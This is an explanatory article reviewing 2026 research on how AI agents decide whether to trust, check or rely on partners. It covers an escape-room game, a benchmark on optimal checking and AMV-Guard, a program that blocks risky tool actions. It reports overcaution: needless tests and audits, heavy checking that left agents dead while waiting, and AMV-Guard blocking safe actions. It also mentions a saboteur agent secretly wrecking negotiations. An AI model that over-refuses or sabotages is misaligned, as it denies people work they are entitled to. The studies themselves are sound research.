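A team that needs someone to check and someone to act can easily end up with no one doing either. Chen built a game around this problem to measure how much language models trust one another. The game builds on Chen's May 2026 preprint, *Trust Under Fire*, about models that checked too much after a partner failed.

### The escape room

Four agents, A to D, have to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password. Each agent has a private arithmetic puzzle, and the answer is one part of the password. For the other three parts, the agent sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, every living agent makes one move:

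- **Pass:** do nothing.
- **Check:** pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. If the two answers match, the checker joins the endorsers. If they differ, the checker's answer appears as a rival.
- **Volunteer:** submit a password, choosing between rival answers where there are any.

If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, one living agent dies at random. Each agent starts a game with four coins, keeps what it has left if it escapes, and otherwise scores zero. Volunteers earn nothing extra, so each round is a volunteer's dilemma.

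Agents A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. In one schedule D is always right. In the other five, each 11 games long, D is wrong in game 1, in games 1 and 2, in games 1 to 3, in games 4 and 5, or in games 1 and 5. The agents carry a running summary between games, but nobody tells them when D is wrong, so they have to work it out from a rival answer to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

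Chen tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

### Fewer checks as a measure of trust

Some models check a lot whatever their partners do. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier ones. If the model with memory checks a reliable team less than its copy does, Chen counts the difference as trust. A second measure is the share of checks aimed at D, which would be 25% if a model checked all four puzzles equally often. Both measures exclude games in which D was wrong, so that the compared games differ only in their history.

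The design has three strengths. Each check costs a coin, so an agent can't show suspicion without giving something up. The puzzles change every game, so an agent can't know D's answer in advance and skip the check for that reason. Each model is compared with its own baseline, so a naturally cautious model doesn't look distrustful.

The checks per game in the table must be totals for all three tested agents, since some exceed the four coins a single agent has.

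| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in game 1 | Score with D always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 3.08 |
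| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 0.86 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed its checking.

Most of the checks that disappeared were of agents other than D. Multiplying each total by the share of checks aimed at D shows that GPT-5.1's checks of D fell from about 0.20 to 0.06 per game, while its checks of the other agents fell from 2.60 to 0.36. Checks of D made up about 6% of the reduction for GPT-5.1, 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for Sonnet and 29% for Opus. The rest were checks of copies of the same model, which almost never got their arithmetic wrong.

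The models may have been learning how their team worked, as well as whether D was reliable. One Opus agent wrote that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", with everyone escaping in a single round. If the copies learn that one of them will volunteer at once, which copies without memory can't do, the game ends before anyone checks. Submitting D's answer unchecked still means trusting D, but a smaller number of checks doesn't show that D's record was the reason.

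The schedules with failures give better evidence that the record mattered. After one failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Opus checked more in the later games than they did with a flawless partner, though less than their memoryless copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its memoryless copy. Chen says a single early failure holds back trust, and it did for these three models, but Sonnet made 2.19 checks per game with a partner that had failed once and 2.20 with one that never had.

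### Who comes under suspicion

Chen found that after agent D failed in game 1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at D. D received 48% of GPT-5.1's checks, compared with 7% for the model's memoryless copy, and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 3% for its copy. For Opus and Sonnet, the share stayed near 25%, so Chen describes them as re-checking the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

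This difference is less clear than it looks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28% is barely more than an equal share, so it went from almost ignoring D to checking D about as often as the others. Opus's share of checks on D matched that of its memoryless copy, but was twice the 12% it aimed at a flawless D. When D failed in both of the first two games, Opus and Sonnet each aimed more than half of their checks at D, so they could evidently single out an agent once they had enough evidence against it.

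Checking everyone after one failure may also be sensible, because when a volunteer dies, the survivors learn that some part of the password was wrong but not which part. Unless someone has checked D's puzzle and posted a different answer, they have no good reason to blame D.

Trust fell most clearly when D was right for three games and then failed twice. Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D was always right, and Sonnet made 2.87 compared with 2.20. These averages include the three games before the failures, so the increase afterwards was probably larger.

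### Clustered failures and slow recovery

Chen reports that two failures close together leave more suspicion than two far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed with the timing of the failures, at 2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet and 2.23 and 2.27 for Opus.

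Chen suggests that the agents reduce two adjacent failures to "D is unreliable" in their running summaries, but rarely do this with scattered failures. According to Chen, the amount of evidence can't explain the result, because the spread schedule has just as many failures and its second one is more recent.

But an agent that only counted D's failures could show some of the same pattern, because of how Chen averages the games. When D fails in games 1 and 2, all nine games in the average come after both failures, but when D fails in games 1 and 5, three of the nine come before the second. Such an agent could know every time D was wrong and estimate the chance of another failure with Laplace's formula. The table averages these estimates over the games Chen counts, assuming 11 games when D is always right, and compares them with the share of each Claude model's checks aimed at D.

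| Games in which D was wrong | Counting agent's average estimate | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 42% | 53% | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 51% | 59% | 45% |

A share of checks isn't a probability, so only the order of the rows can be compared with the counting agent's. Opus's results put all six rows in the same order as the counting agent's. They also count against a general rule about clusters, because a smaller share of Opus's checks went to D after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 5. Sonnet's results don't fit the counting agent, because two spread failures had no more effect on its choice of whom to check than none, and three early failures had less effect than two.

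A Bayesian who believed that D's reliability could change might seem likely to react more to clusters, since two failures in a row could mean that D had just become worse. *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* uses a Bayesian model of this kind, the Dynamic Belief Model, to describe how people learn. In this model, the true rate may be replaced before any trial by a new one drawn at random from the prior. If the chance of this is 10% per game and the prior is uniform, the probability that D fails in game 6 after two failures in the first five games is as follows.

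| Games in which D was wrong | If reliability can change | If reliability is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 35% | 43% |
| 1 and 5 | 46% | 43% |
| 4 and 5 | 56% | 43% |

This Bayesian therefore reacts strongly to a cluster of failures only when the cluster is recent. Three good games largely offset failures in games 1 and 2. Over the games that Chen counts, its average estimate is 36% when D fails in games 1 and 2 and 39% when D fails in games 1 and 5, the reverse of what the Claude models' checks suggest. Simple forgetting would have the same problem, because it would also make the early cluster matter less. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* argues that people follow recent events because precise beliefs take mental effort to maintain, which makes old observations fade exponentially.

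The changing-reliability model predicts more suspicion after later failures, and it fits GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro better. In games 9 to 11, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5, and 82% after failures in games 1 and 2. The shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 43% and 21%. Opus did the opposite, aiming 39% of its checks at D after the later failures and 55% after the earlier ones, which Chen interprets as the lasting effect of a good first impression.

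Alternatively, the two schedules may have given the agents different evidence. After an unexplained death in game 1, agents may check more in game 2, and if D is wrong again, they are likely to catch it. If D is right in game 2, the checks find no error, and the agents may never learn who caused the first death. Telling agents about every failure would separate this explanation from Chen's, because clustering should then have an effect only through the agents' memory or reasoning.

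Trust recovered slowly in all these schedules. Models checked less as D kept giving right answers, but by game 11 most still checked more than they did with a flawless partner. A counting agent also recovers slowly. After a failure in game 1, it needs nine clean games to reach the estimate it would otherwise have reached after four.

### Scores and causes of death

GPT-5.1 had the highest score on every schedule, from 3.80 coins per agent when D was always right to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest on every schedule, between 0.69 and 1.17. The ranking of the other models varied by schedule. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost tied for first when D was always right but fell to 1.92 when D failed in games 1 and 2, and to 1.86 when D failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro when D was always right, at 3.08, but higher on those two schedules, at 2.71 and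 2.70. Chen concludes that there is no single best trust policy. That may well be true in general, although GPT-5.1 did best on every schedule in this experiment.

The next table covers the five schedules with failures. The death rates are the share of agents that died in an average game, calculated from Chen's figures for survival and causes of death.

| Model | Checks per game | Passwords submitted per game | Died because nobody volunteered | Died from a wrong password | Average score |
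|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 1.69 | 11% | 5% | 2.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 1.43 | 12% | 4% | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 14% | 3% | 2.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 1.48 | 20% | 6% | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 1.52 | 22% | 4% | 2.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 0.86 | 56% | 0.6% | 0.91 |

Most deaths in every team happened because nobody volunteered. This caused 68% of deaths for GPT-5.1 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's frequent checking protected its agents from wrong passwords, which killed fewer than 1 in 100 of them per game, but more than half died while the team waited.

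Chen interprets this as agents failing to decide because they failed to form trust, but the data can't show which failure came first. A check uses up a turn in which the agent could have volunteered, so heavy checking causes delay. But an agent unwilling to risk volunteering would also have more turns left for checking, so Flash's agents might have hesitated just as long without checks.

### Does forming trust raise the score?

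GPT-5.4-mini is a counterexample to the link Chen draws between high scores and trust formation. It formed little trust by Chen's measure, yet with a reliable partner it scored 3.44, more than Opus or Sonnet. It had less to learn because it checked little from the start. Even its memoryless copy made only 1.94 checks per game, fewer than Sonnet made after learning that D was reliable.

With a reliable partner, the six models rank in the same order by score as by fewest checks. Opus gave up the most checks but came fourth in score. In the schedules with failures, fewer checks again went with higher scores, apart from a virtual tie between the Claude models. This is partly because the score is measured in coins and each check costs one coin. With a reliable partner, Sonnet fell 0.92 coins short of a perfect 4, and about 0.73 of that went on checks.

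Trust formation may still have helped the models that showed it. Opus would presumably have scored lower if it had kept making almost five checks a game. Measuring the benefit would require comparing each model's score with its memoryless copy's, but Chen gives no scores for the copies. GPT-5.4-mini did worse than both Claude models on every schedule with failures, so checking little from the start didn't protect it when D was unreliable.

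The rules favor agents that check very little. Suppose an agent with four coins is ready to volunteer in the first round, doubts only D's answer, and expects nobody else to volunteer. If D is wrong with probability p, volunteering at once leaves the agent with 4 × (1 − p) coins on average. Checking first costs one coin, and the agent then has a 1 in 4 chance of dying at the end of the round, so it can expect at most 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 coins. Checking is better only if p is above about 44%.

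If someone else is about to volunteer, a check is worth even less, because the game will probably end before the agent can use the result. D was wrong in only 9%, 18% or 27% of games, depending on the schedule. An agent that knew these rates and wanted the most coins would never have checked D in the first round. The agents didn't know the rates, and right after a failure it was reasonable to think p was much higher.

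Death in this game is also temporary, since a dead agent loses at most four coins and returns for the next game. Making death permanent would change the result less than one might expect, because waiting can also be fatal. For an agent that cared only about survival, the threshold for checking would fall from 44% to 25%, the same as for the four agents with the escape plan.

Chen uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to argue that requiring agents to check as much as possible would not make them safer. That is true when delay is as dangerous as it is in this game. If agents could wait safely and a wrong answer cost a thousand coins, Flash might have ranked first and GPT-5.1 last.

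### Small samples, easy puzzles and older models

Chen ran each model only five times on the reliable schedule and ten times on each of the others. The games within a run depend on one another, so Chen rightly resampled whole runs when calculating the margins of error. But margins based on five runs are often too narrow. The reliable runs also had no fixed length, and a longer run would lower a model's average by including more of the late games, when the model has stopped checking. The large drops in checking are probably real, since they appear in four models from three companies. Small differences between models or schedules are much less certain, and Chen treats comparisons between models as descriptive.

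The puzzles were sums with one- or two-digit numbers, so checks were almost perfectly reliable and agents never had to decide how far to trust them. D also behaved the same whether or not anyone was checking, so the experiment can't show how models would handle a partner that lies when it expects to get away with it. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) uses richer tasks, in which a main agent has to combine private records held by other agents. Its reliable setting includes only tasks that a separate model with all the records solves in three out of three runs, which helps rule out failures caused by the task itself.

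Reasoning settings also differed by company, which may account for part of the difference between models. OpenAI's models used high reasoning effort, while Anthropic's and Google's mostly adjusted their amount of reasoning automatically.

All six models now have successors. By October 2026, Chu and Huang were testing GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, among others. They also point out that an agent that becomes more cautious after a partner's failure may still react poorly, by paying for far more protection than it needs. Chen's measure detects the reaction but has no best policy to compare it with.

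### What fewer checks can tell us

Researchers who study people and machines usually treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). In those terms, Chen measured reliance, and says the results show nothing about what the models believe. The measure is most useful if reliance in one situation predicts reliance in others, but some evidence suggests it doesn't.

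Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared three ways of measuring how much a model trusts another copy of itself:

- **Questionnaire:** 18 questions that psychologists use to study trust in close relationships, such as whether the other is dependable.
- **Investment:** games in which a model decides how much of its budget to give to a partner, who receives a multiple of the sum and may return some of it. The budget was 10, 1,000 or 100,000 dollars.
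- **Persuasion:** whether a model abandons its usual answer after the partner argues against it. The topics were 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians.

The study tested 24 ways of building trust, including three rounds of small talk, friendly conversations written in advance, and instructions that described the partner as a long-time collaborator. If all three measures of trust captured the same thing, anything that raised one should have raised the others.

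The measures of trust mostly did not agree. Correlations between questionnaire scores and investments ranged from −0.04 to −0.54, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the 24 methods identically and 0 that they were unrelated. Investments and persuasion are both measures of behavior, but their correlations ranged from −0.04 to −0.26. The two sets of persuasion questions, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.88. In one case, a model learned that its partner was a trusted confidant, and the two then chatted. On average, this raised the model's stated faith in the partner by 12 percentage points and made it 18 points more likely to change its answer to a disputed question, but it cut the amount invested at the highest stakes by 13 points.

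Buyl and colleagues describe the relationship between stated trust and behavior as weak to strongly negative, but "weak" is the safer description. With only 24 methods, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could easily be chance, and only 2 of the 21 correlations between different kinds of measure are stronger than that. Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

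None of the three measures involved paying for a check, and small talk is no evidence of whether a partner is right. Measures might agree better when a partner has a real record, as D did, but Chen's two measures still sometimes disagree. After failures in games 1 and 2, Sonnet checked no more than it did with a flawless partner, so by the first measure it had lost no trust. But more than half of its checks were now aimed at D, so by the second measure it had lost a great deal.

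Asking models directly whom they trust is no simpler, because their answers can differ from their choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that eight models, asked in 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms, all rated the experts higher on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with one source right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and asked them to bet on one. Most favored the algorithm, often when it was the worse predictor. When the researchers repeated the tests with newer models in January 2026, the models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and the gap between their stated trust and their choices had slightly reversed. Correcting for the gap found in one generation of models could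 therefore make the next generation's answers less accurate.

Models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behavior in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's behavior correlated more strongly with other models' answers about themselves (0.35) than with its own (0.24). A developer who needs to know whether an agent will check a supplier's figures should therefore watch it handle figures at realistic stakes. Whether a friendly partner could talk the agent into revealing a password needs a separate test, because an agent that checks figures carefully may still be easy to persuade.

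## How close AI agents come to the best checking policy

Researchers can tell whether an agent made too many or too few checks only if they can calculate the best choice. Chu and Huang wrote 324 tasks that allow this for their October 2026 benchmark. In each one, a language model makes three decisions in a row about imperfect partners, such as whether to give a partner a job, test it, help it or pay for a backup. The instructions include all the probabilities and costs, so the model only has to work out what follows from them, without estimating p, r or L.

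### How the benchmark grades a choice

Chu and Huang work backwards from the last decision, the same method that gave the stopping rule for the 10,000-dollar parcel. An action's expected total cost is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best choice after every possible result. The best action has the lowest total, and the regret of any other action is how much higher its total is.

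One task consists of a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a larger job of type X. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type. It succeeds 90% of the time on types it is good at and 30% of the time on the others. The penalties for failure on the three jobs are 4, 8 and 12, and the penalties for using a backup that guarantees success are 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change makes the partner equally likely to be good or bad at X, whatever it was before.

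At the start, the partner has a 72% chance of succeeding at either type. Delegating the first job therefore has an expected loss of 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, and delegating the Y job 2.24, both less than a backup. The best choice for the last job depends on how the first one went:

- After a success, the partner has a 72.5% chance of being good at X, allowing for the software change. Delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, so the agent should delegate again.
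- After a failure, that chance is 35%. Delegating has an expected loss of 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup.

Delegating the first job gives an expected total cost of 6.63. An agent that instead buys a backup for that job never sees how the partner performs, and its expected total cost is 7.54. The difference, 0.91, is the agent's regret, of which 0.68 is the higher immediate cost and 0.23 is the value of the evidence it missed.

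GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three steps in 96.9% of the tasks, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. The table gives average regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst actions. Its last two columns cover 74 tasks that begin with a choice about testing.

| Model | Optimal at all three steps | Average regret | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
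|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 5 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence of poor judgement, because an answer that the scoring program couldn't read ended the task and counted as an error. This happened in at least 41 of the 72 tasks that DeepSeek failed.

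### Tests that were not worth buying

In the 74 tasks about testing, the model works with two partners and may pay to test one of them before the work starts. One of the partners may later be replaced. Testing is the best choice in 42 of these tasks and a waste in the other 32.

Sonnet bought a test in 29 of the 32 tasks where it shouldn't have, and failed to buy one in only 2 of the 42 where it should have. It seems to have tested almost regardless of what a test was worth. Haiku often made both errors, buying 21 needless tests and skipping 8 useful ones.

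Of the 108 needless tests the seven models bought, 107 were of the partner that was certain to stay. Focusing on that partner is reasonable because evidence about it stays useful for longer. But 61 of the 108 tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision later.

In other cases the test had some value but cost too much. In one task, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source of counterexamples. The result lowers the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying the test raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except Sol bought the test. In Gemini's run, the source then succeeded and Gemini made the best choices for the rest of the task, so the outcome alone would not have shown that buying the test was a mistake.

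Some needless checks may depend on details that don't affect their value, such as an unrelated remark or the order of tools in a menu. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a DeepSeek model a door to open and a register showing which key worked. The model could inspect the key first, but the inspection would only repeat the register. It inspected the key in 14 of 48 runs. When the conversation began with a remark that penguins are birds and a short acknowledgement, it did so in none of 48. In a follow-up experiment, it inspected the key first in 9 of 12 runs when the inspection tool was listed first in the menu, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. These results come from only one model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

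The value of information is also harder to work out in a large problem. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and left out facts that only a simulated human operator knew. They used an optimization program to find which missing facts would change the best plan, and paired many of these with similar facts that wouldn't. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline doesn't.

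The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered before submitting a plan, and 32% to 41% of the matching facts that didn't matter. In the main group of large tasks, even that small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task in that group but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all 43 tasks, its first plan was impossible to carry out 58% of the time. When it had all the facts from the start, its plans were nearly optimal, so its weakness was in choosing what to ask.

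### Learning from ordinary work

An agent can also learn about a partner by giving it work and seeing what happens. In 15 of Chu and Huang's tasks, the best first choice is slightly worse in the short term but gives evidence that improves later choices. Sol made that choice in all 15 tasks, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none.

In one example, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an immediate expected cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for following only the better adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while an agent that follows one adviser learns whether that adviser was right. Over all three decisions, the average cost is 8.681 for following one adviser and 9.282 for reserving both. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both, which lowered their immediate expected cost by 0.023 but raised their expected cost over all three decisions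 by 0.60.

Seven of these tasks have a counterpart in which the model can buy similar evidence as an explicit audit, and buying it is the right choice. Sonnet bought the right audit in all seven counterparts but made the wrong first choice in all seven ordinary versions. It overlooked what it could learn by relying on a partner, but it didn't undervalue evidence in general. It was willing to pay for something called an audit even when the audit was worthless.

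### Correct beliefs and poor choices

A model may also react to the right evidence and still choose badly. Chu and Huang gave the models 36 pairs of histories, only some of which called for a change of choice. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choices exactly when they should have in all 36 pairs. But Sonnet got at least one of the two choices wrong in five pairs, DeepSeek in two and Gemini in one.

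In one pair of scenarios, a partner has either passed or failed a quality check, and the model chooses a contract for the remaining work. The ordinary contract is best after a pass. After a failure, the model should pay more for a contract that rewards performance. Gemini and Sonnet bought the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. They were right to buy more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they bought too much in both cases.

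Giving models the correct probabilities helped only a little. In 24 tasks, Chu and Huang added the exact probability of each possible state of the partners, given the evidence so far. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. Across all seven models, 18 of 396 comparable decisions improved and 10 got worse. Each model did each task only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

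Being given the probabilities made much more difference to the model that Ding and colleagues tested with its thinking mode on than to Chu and Huang's models. That model had no other way of learning them, while Chu and Huang's models could calculate them from the rules. Most of the choices Chu and Huang's models made were also already right, so there was less to improve.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found a similar gap over a longer period. Four models managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port, came and went. The models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their costs were scored on a scale where 0 is a fixed ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 is a Bayesian program that sees the same data as the models. The program also knew the true probabilities of each problem, so no model could fairly be expected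 to score 1. The scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two models did worse than the fixed rule. In the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem, those two ran out of stock less often than the other two, which suggests that they spent too much on protection.

### Knowing who the saboteur is

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) separated beliefs from choices more directly. Five AI agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, with up to 15 proposals for each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, and they carried only these scores into the next. Each score is an agent's opinion of a partner, closer to 1 − p than to a decision to act without checking.

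Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of forming the scores. In one, the agent reports good and bad behavior, and a program applies Laplace's formula, giving less weight to older negotiations. With all three methods, honest agents in the main setting gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth negotiation. But the scores alone never led to significantly more deals than agents reached without scores.

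The agents did better when Sarker and colleagues also told them how to use the scores in proposals and votes. The table shows results for Grok 4.1 Fast, a 2025 model, in groups with one hard bargainer and three more flexible agents. The ranges cover the three ways of forming scores.

| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores | 35.5–45.0% |
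| The same scores, with advice on using them | 61.5–66.0% |
| Random scores, with the same advice | 55.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with the same advice | 49.0% |

The advice raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, although the agents knew no more about their partners than before. Part of that gain may have come from the advice itself, since agents with random scores reached more deals than those with none. However, the difference was not statistically significant. When agents had the advice from the first negotiation and formed their own scores, up to 68.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, 23 percentage points more than without scores.

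The saboteur will probably vote no, so a deal needs the votes of all four honest agents. Many negotiations failed because a single honest agent rejected a deal that was good enough for it. Most of these agents had identified the saboteur, but only 0.8% noticed in their private reasoning that this made their vote decisive. Some thought the saboteur's opposition meant the deal would fail whatever they did.

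Agents that judged their partners better did not gain more. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur about 98% of the time when it chose its own criteria, but its agreement rate rose by at most 16 points. It ignored or set aside its scores in 74% to 94% of the decisive rejections, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

Agreement is only a rough measure of good choices. Sarker and colleagues couldn't calculate the best policy, and an agent told to bargain hard may be right to reject an acceptable offer early. Holding out until the negotiation fails is harder to defend, because every project had a deal that would have satisfied all four honest agents.

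### Training a model to act on its doubts

Agents can make the opposite error and stop gathering evidence while several answers still seem possible. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three small open models solve visual puzzles, such as finding an object under one of four cups. Before each move, the model listed the answers it still considered possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the list had several answers, the model still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzles.

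Ordinary training can encourage guessing because it rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer based on evidence. Sin and colleagues instead had the simulator calculate the exact probability of each answer after every move. If the object could still be under either of two cups, the model received a large penalty for guessing, even if it guessed correctly.

After this training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Their accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points on average because they waited for more evidence. With the same amount of evidence, they were no more accurate than before. The training needs a simulator that can calculate the probabilities, but the improvement carried over to two sets of tasks that the models hadn't trained on.

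### AMV-Guard

A developer can also leave the calculation to a separate program, such as AMV-Guard, the memory checker that Wang and colleagues placed between an agent and its tools. It works in six steps:

1. It lets through actions that change nothing, and examines the rest.
2. It lists the facts that the action depends on. For a text message, these include the recipient's number and whether the phone has a mobile connection. A language model and a set of rules about the tools each propose facts for the list.
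3. It estimates the probability that each remembered fact is wrong from details such as its age, its source and any conflicting memories. Wang and colleagues fitted this estimate to earlier cases.
4. It calculates the expected loss from going ahead, which depends on what could go wrong. Sending a message to the wrong person, for example, has its own cost.
5. It buys the check with the highest value after subtracting its price. If no single check is worth buying, it looks for two that are worth buying together.
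6. It updates the probabilities after each result and repeats the calculation. In the end it allows the action or refuses it. If a necessary fact is at least 95% likely to be false, it sends the agent back to make a new plan.

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. They altered the environment after the agent had formed its memories, so that many were out of date. The table compares AMV-Guard with three simpler policies. "Plan all checks in advance" uses the same probabilities and losses as AMV-Guard but doesn't reconsider its choice of checks after each result.

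| Policy | Harmful actions | Average checking cost | Cases in which an action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always check | 23.67% | 1.98 | 62.67% | 74.6% |
| Plan all checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.83% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.17% | 73.9% |

The agent that always checked bought the most checks but still took harmful actions in almost a quarter of cases. After running the available checks, it usually went ahead without checking whether the remaining risk was too high. The policy that planned its checks in advance estimated that risk, and it also took no harmful actions. So the safety came mainly from estimating the risk and refusing to act when it was too high. Choosing each check based on the last result cut the cost by about a third.

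Choosing checks carefully matters less when they use almost no resources. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) found that always checking did best in that case, because deciding whether to check used about as many resources as checking.

### The price of refusing

AMV-Guard allowed an action in only 44.17% of cases, but only a third of the actions that agents originally proposed were safe. It allowed all of those, and another 11% of cases went ahead after the agent revised its plan. In 31.83% of cases, the agent finished after feedback without taking any approved action, which was often sensible when the memory behind the plan was wrong. The remaining 24% ended in refusal.

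Refusals therefore blocked no safe proposals in this test, though a better planner might have found a safe way to do some of the refused tasks. Agents with AMV-Guard also completed more tasks than agents that always proceeded, but this did not hold for every model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard again stopped every harmful action, but the agent completed 70.2% of its tasks, compared with 77.2% when it always proceeded.

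The 0% figure also leaves out 40 test cases (of 640) in which the agent had misunderstood the request or chosen the wrong action. Checking memories doesn't prevent such mistakes. Harm from any cause still occurred in 7.03% of cases.

### When the inputs are guesses

In this test AMV-Guard had good estimates of p, because Wang and colleagues could fit them to many similar cases with known answers. When they used the raw confidence attached to the memories instead, it was so high that no check seemed worthwhile. AMV-Guard ran no checks and allowed harmful actions in 65.83% of cases, almost as many as if it had always proceeded. With estimates fitted to a tenth of the data, it allowed harmful actions in 3.4% of cases but also blocked 14% of the safe actions.

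Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the reliability of each check, including those that were right only 70% of the time. They didn't test what happens when a check is less reliable than stated, an error that could make AMV-Guard stop checking too early.

The losses came partly from earlier cases and partly from values that people set. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the loss, L. AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions at the high setting, but it allowed them in 64.2% of cases at the medium setting because it classed the loss as tolerable. Someone who mistakenly entered a medium loss for a very harmful action would get the same decisions as in the medium setting, and no check of the memories could reveal the mistake.

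AMV-Guard also has to identify which facts matter, because it can't check a fact that isn't on its list. When Wang and colleagues gave it unfamiliar tools, new data formats or loosely worded text, it missed 4% to 8% of the critical facts, and harmful actions went ahead in 8% to 15% of cases.

The core of AMV-Guard was then moved to AppWorld, a different simulated environment, and its estimates were refitted there. Harmful actions went ahead in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% when the agent always proceeded. But AMV-Guard now blocked about 30% of the safe actions, and the agent completed 28% of its tasks instead of 35.5%. Always checking was slightly safer, at 6.32%, but the agent completed only 11% of its tasks. These figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks.

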